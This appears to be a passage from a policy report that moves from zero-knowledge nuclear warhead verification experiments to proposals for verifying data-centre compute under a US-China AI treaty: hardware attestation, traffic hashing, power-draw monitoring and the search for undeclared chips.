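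Philippe and colleagues then tried the method with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a metal hood in place of a warhead, with a row of seven detectors behind them. For each arrangement they added up ten exposures, which gave an N_max of 1,191 bubbles.

They scored each object by squaring each detector's difference from N_max, dividing it by the variance expected from chance, and adding up the results for all seven detectors. A genuine object should score about 7, or 1 per detector.

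| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine object scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47 percent |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453 | practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The genuine object passed, and the inspector would have learned nothing about the cubes. The test easily caught three of the fakes. It would also reject the aluminium one with a 5 percent cut-off agreed beforehand, but not with a 1 percent cut-off. Errors in calibrating the detectors and measuring the reference had made the expected variance two to three times larger than necessary. Longer exposures during preparation would remove most of this excess and could make the result much sharper.

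This is good evidence that the physics works, but the test was far from a real warhead inspection. The cubes contained no nuclear material, and the team used one angle and one neutron energy. A host trying to cheat on a treaty would also design its fake more carefully than the team did by moving a cube.

### How the secret could still get out

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons, reviewed the method. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the method's most important strengths, because it gives her confidence even if the host owns the equipment and the data. They were more worried about failed tests. If the neutron source stopped immediately, detector A would still show its 600 preloaded bubbles, and the inspector could subtract to get the 400. A warhead slightly out of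 position would leave faint edges in the image, and over many inspections these might add up to a usable outline.

Inspectors will also want to see the system reject a fake before they rely on it, but a rejection reveals part of the preload. The panel suggested mixing all the detectors in a box before anyone counts them, so that the inspector would see that some counts were wrong but not which part of the warhead they came from. Even then, the panel thought the spread of the counts might reveal some information.

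A computer can run another round of a cryptographic protocol in seconds, but each inspection measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that anyone would do many more than tens of measurements for each object.

The largest gap is the reference warhead. The method proves that objects match each other, but as the panel pointed out, they could all be empty containers. Glaser and colleagues would let the inspector choose the reference from a deployed missile. This is sensible, because a country that put dummies on its own missiles would weaken its defences to fool an inspector. But somebody then has to guard that warhead continuously through every later inspection, so the initialization problem from the British and Norwegian exercise remains, though it is smaller here.

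*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of a different neutron imager. The researchers judge its alarm rates for mismatched objects high enough to encourage a host to comply, and they are working towards the approval that nuclear sites would require. The 2014 proposal also suggested comparing other kinds of confidential data this way, and some proposals for AI treaties draw on similar ideas to check chips and data centres.

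### What governments have used

Governments have used simpler checks. From 1993 to 2013 the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting uranium from dismantled weapons, and American monitors could follow the dilution. Treaties that limited missiles and bombers let inspectors count them. Britain and the United States have run increasingly realistic dismantling exercises together, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2017). But a 1958 agreement allows them to share classified weapons information, so they can skip the hardest part of the problem, hiding the design from inspectors.

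No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to confirm that an object is a warhead. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium system in 2009, seven years after the governments lost interest. Technical doubts played a part, but politics seems to have mattered more. The initiative had a workable method for its limited purpose and a nearly finished contract, but it ended because two new governments did not want to continue it. Later treaties did not limit warheads in storage, so nobody needed to finish the harder methods.

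Even a perfect test would apply only to the warheads that a host presents. A country with 1,000 could declare 900, and all 900 would pass. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose that states track their warheads with cryptographic commitments, which work like the hashes in a document review. States could then prove that their totals respect a treaty without publishing the details. This would stop a host from quietly changing its list, but to find the other 100 warheads, inspectors would need outside evidence, such as production records, or the right to visit undeclared sites.

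The prospects for such inspections worsened in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired. The next day, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), a senior State Department official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had to move beyond older ideas of arms control.

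## Proposals for checking data centres under an AI treaty

No known AI treaty lets one state check what another runs in its data centres. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but only in general terms. Their presidents agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. In November the presidents agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military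 AI*.

Researchers have proposed much more than diplomats have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the limit. The checks such an agreement would need exist only as designs, laboratory experiments and small pilots.

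### What a state would have to prove

Imagine a treaty that forbids training any model with more than an agreed amount of computing. A state declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and reports that all of them spent June answering users' questions, which developers call inference. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the proof into two claims, each with two parts:

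- The declared work is what the state says it is. The chips really ran the declared models on the declared data, and those models obey the treaty's rules.
- Nothing undeclared ran. The declared data centre did no other large job, and the state has no secret data centre that could have done one.

Baker and colleagues consider only jobs that keep thousands of advanced chips busy for months. This spares small users from intrusive checks and gives inspectors some room for error, though less than it seems. In 30 days, 100,000 chips supply 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors match 95 percent of those hours to declared work, the remaining 3.6 million are enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole month, which is already a job of the size the treaty is meant to control.

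A state that wants to cheat will choose the part that inspectors check least well. If the four checks would catch a violation 95, 90, 90 and 30 percent of the time, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 percent, and improving the first three checks would not raise it.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and grouped the possible checks into six layers:

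| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they run | Most detailed view of the computing | The checking state may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
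| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signals, and trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
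| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | A state can do it alone | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

In principle, a full version of any one layer could cover all four parts of the proof, with the others as backup. Three independent layers that each caught a violation half the time would together catch it 87.5 percent of the time. But the layers that rely on people are not entirely independent, because a loyal team that keeps quiet in interviews is also unlikely to produce a whistleblower.

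The three technical layers are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research advances substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. They also warn that the checks could leak secrets or give too much power to whoever runs them.

### Physical access in place of unfinished technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that a treaty could work soon, mainly because more intrusive inspections can partly make up for technology that is not ready. For example, inspectors could establish where a state's AI chips are by visiting its data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. They could start immediately, but the state would have to let them in. Alternatively, each chip could prove its rough location by how quickly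 it answers servers around the world. Nobody would have to enter the building, but the method needs chips whose secret keys their owner cannot extract, and those probably do not exist yet.

One practical proposal is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model together. Inspectors would need to see the hardware and keep watching it, but not to read any code.

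*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. By that estimate, a treaty signed now would depend on inspectors for at least five years.

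Granting access is politically difficult, however. In their 2010 exercise, Britain withheld even its building plans from Norway, a close ally. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two options that would remain if states did not trust any of the monitoring. They could let rivals see everything that runs on their chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. A shutdown is easy to check, but it gives up all the economic value of the chips.

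### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

One technical proposal is specific enough to follow from start to finish. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself secret, but it cannot change its account of the traffic later. They have in mind a data centre that answers users' requests:

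1. The inspected state closes every connection between its AI chips and the outside world except one monitored route. The device sits on that route, just inside the point where the data centre removes the internet's encryption.
2. Data travels in packets, whose labels and timing could carry hidden messages. The device overwrites the free parts of the labels with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
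3. The device hashes the contents of the packets in groups of, for example, 150. If each packet carries one token, the first hash might cover a 120-token answer and the first 30 tokens of the next one.
4. The hashes, and nothing else, travel to the checking state along a separate optical fibre. Both states record when each hash arrives.
5. The inspected state stores the full traffic. The checking state can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it.
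6. A separate facility runs the declared model on the stored prompts, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the result matches the original hash, the declared work accounts for that traffic.

Grouping packets in the third step also stops a rival from working out what was hashed by trying every possibility. A single token has only about 200,000 possible values, but a group of 100 or more packets has far too many to try.

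If a state falsified one record in 1,000, the checking state would have a 96 percent chance of catching it with 3,200 random challenges. At 150 tokens each, the challenges would cover 480,000 tokens, which one chip could generate in four minutes at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume. In practice, the check would take longer, because the facility has to load the model and often regenerate answers from the beginning.

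Storage is not a serious obstacle either. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost.

### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

The designers of nuclear information barriers had to persuade two hostile states to trust one machine. An AI treaty would face the same problem, and a modern processor is much harder to inspect than a simple radiation detector. Somebody could tamper with the chip's design or manufacture, and nobody can repair such a flaw after it leaves the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of the available tests, which found that no single test gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

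In this design, each state relies only on its own equipment. An optical splitter, a simple component that divides a beam of light, gives the inspected state a copy of everything sent to the checking state. The inspected state calculates the hashes itself and would notice any extra data. It also controls when the hashes leave, so that the hashing processor cannot signal by sending some of them early or late. The checking state has its own splitter after that stage and can confirm that no hash changed on the way.

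The random numbers in the second step need similar care, because whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each state therefore picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The combined number is unpredictable as long as at least one state chose at random.

The method still needs a neutral intermediary for the last step, re-running the samples. The facility that does this needs the inspected state's model and its users' conversations, and computers that can run a large model are far too complicated for this kind of mutual checking with a splitter alone. The checking state has to believe that the facility ran the model, and the inspected state has to believe that the facility reveals only "match" or "no match". Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of the facility to others.

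Nobody has built the device yet, though its proposers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a hidden computation out of the building, but only if the monitored route were the sole way out, and it would not directly stop the computation. The proposers consider the largest remaining gap to be that a model's answers are not always exactly reproducible, so the replay used to check them has to tolerate small differences. Software that makes a model give identical answers every time would close most of this gap, and some developers already use it.

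The samples show that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. If declared work kept the chips almost fully busy, they had no time for a second large job. If it used only half of the data centre's capacity in June, inspectors need another way to find out whether the other half was idle.

### Measuring a chip's electricity

Every computation uses electricity, which a meter on the power cable can measure without relying on the chip. But the energy used per operation varies a great deal, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this effect on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips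 run faster at some settings than at others. In a practical test, the researchers hid at least 41 percent.

Under the strictest conditions considered, including a right to re-run the declared work, the limit on undetected work fell to 5.9 percent. That is a big improvement, but if the figure held for a whole data centre of 100,000 chips, the undetected work could still equal the output of 5,900 of them.

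Total energy is a poor guide to how much computing took place, but the pattern of the current might show whether a chip is doing its declared work. To test this, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of that work alone, with no examples of AI training, and used separate recordings to set the alarm threshold. The monitor scored the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work.

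| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows of prohibited training flagged, including training disguised in five ways | At least 99.9 percent |
| Training episodes hidden among declared work and detected | 188 of 188 |
| Typical delay before the alarm | 3 seconds |
| False alarms while the chip generated text | None in 28 minutes |
| False alarms while the chip was idle | 1 in 8.35 hours |

The first figure comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method, so the others, from a separate test day, are better evidence. But even on the test day, an alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 episodes began. The 28 minutes without a false alarm are also too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour during text generation.

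Even the good result would be hard to use at scale. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They could react only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, since a large training run needs many chips at once. This would filter out independent false alarms, but a change in temperature or software might set off many chips together. Kimpson tested the monitor on one chip running a small model, and did not test it against an operator who adapts to it.

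The recordings of declared work are the more fundamental problem. If they leave out a legitimate kind of work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the error is obvious. But if prohibited work gets into them, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Kimpson compares this to the problem of proving that a reference warhead is genuine. A neutral intermediary could witness the recordings and later test the monitor by running known training on the chip. It would have to return whenever the operator introduced a substantially different kind of work, which could happen often at an AI company.

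An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The cause could be a forbidden training run, a weather simulation or a mistake in the paperwork, so the inspectors would still have to investigate.

### Chips that report what they run

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer, meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. Companies mostly use it to process private data on rented computers. A treaty would make more use of attestation, a feature in which the chip signs a report of the software it has loaded.

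According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and puts the hashes in a signed report. The report must also contain a fresh random number supplied by the checking party, so the inspected party cannot hand over an old report. The checking party then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

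Confidential computing could do much of what a treaty needs. Chips could sign a certificate for every model they train, stating which code and data were used. A neutral intermediary could also test a secret model with secret questions without either side seeing the other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The technology has also become more practical for large models. On Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, the protection extends to the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

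*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip manufacturers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack, so users must also trust whoever houses the chips. A bank that rents computers can reasonably expect the cloud company to guard the building. A treaty would rely more on the chips' own protection, because the building's owner is the party under suspicion.

A second problem is that China would have to trust certificates from American manufacturers such as Nvidia and Intel, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Ordinary flaws are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Some flaws are in the hardware itself and can't be fixed by an update. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

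Ansari thinks a treaty could accept a lower standard, in which tampering is possible but leaves traces that an inspector can find, much as the IAEA relies on seals. That is sensible if inspectors visit often enough to look for the traces, so attestation would reduce the need for visits without ending it.

### Data centres that nobody declares

All these devices sit in buildings that a state has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and inspectors could follow them from the factory.

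Chips that are already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to their owners, but linked only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Barnett warns that some chips may also be at military sites that a state will not open to inspectors.

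Hidden chips get harder to find as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, it would take about 1,100 chips in two years at the slow end of that range and about three chips at the fast end. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of a treaty to stop working.

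### Who could be the neutral

States might send their own inspectors instead of using a neutral intermediary, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. Each state would trust its own inspectors, but in an AI data centre they would be experts with close access to the models and algorithms their government most wants from its rival.

An international agency modelled on the IAEA is the most familiar alternative. It could count chips, look after cameras and seals, witness recordings and draw the random samples. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to governments through the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency on the same model could not punish either country. It could still warn one that the other had probably cheated, and the warned country could then leave the treaty. Like METR, the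 agency would have to recruit from a small pool of experts with ties to the companies it inspects.

A third state with no leading AI company would have a strong motive to copy any model it was guarding, because a stolen model is much easier to use than a stolen warhead design. A country without plutonium cannot do much with a warhead design, but a small group of chips can run a large model, which may be only about a terabyte of data and fit on an ordinary hard drive. The state's apparent impartiality would be more useful in jobs that involve no secrets, such as hosting meetings or choosing which hashes to challenge.

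The best option for re-running samples is probably a facility that the two sides secure together. Baker and colleagues describe one in which the checking state supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it knows the tests are real. The inspected state doesn't have to trust those computers because it controls the space around them. It blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much information gets out. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", though it would not have to be very big because there are few samples.

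The neutral intermediary could also be software. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside a trusted execution environment and examines the inspected party's confidential files. Both sides can read the auditor's source code beforehand. This would be much cheaper than a building full of inspectors, but it depends on the same chips, and both states would also have to trust the AI model's judgement.

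Even with attestation, somebody has to decide which software is acceptable. *Double Blind Evals* presents it as an advantage that each participant can check the signatures itself, without a central authority. *Beyond Training* (2026) includes the opposite argument, that an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and that a coalition of states should set up a shared one. The two views are largely compatible, because two governments can both find a signature genuine and still disagree about whether the software it describes obeys the treaty. A shared authority would help settle that disagreement.

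Whoever gets the job, both states will have more confidence in equipment they helped to design. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop checks that both trust. Two companies have begun building hardware. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that its engineers are testing two methods, network taps and re-running declared work, on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing other mechanisms on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these mechanisms, controls the test plan, and publishes both failures and successes.
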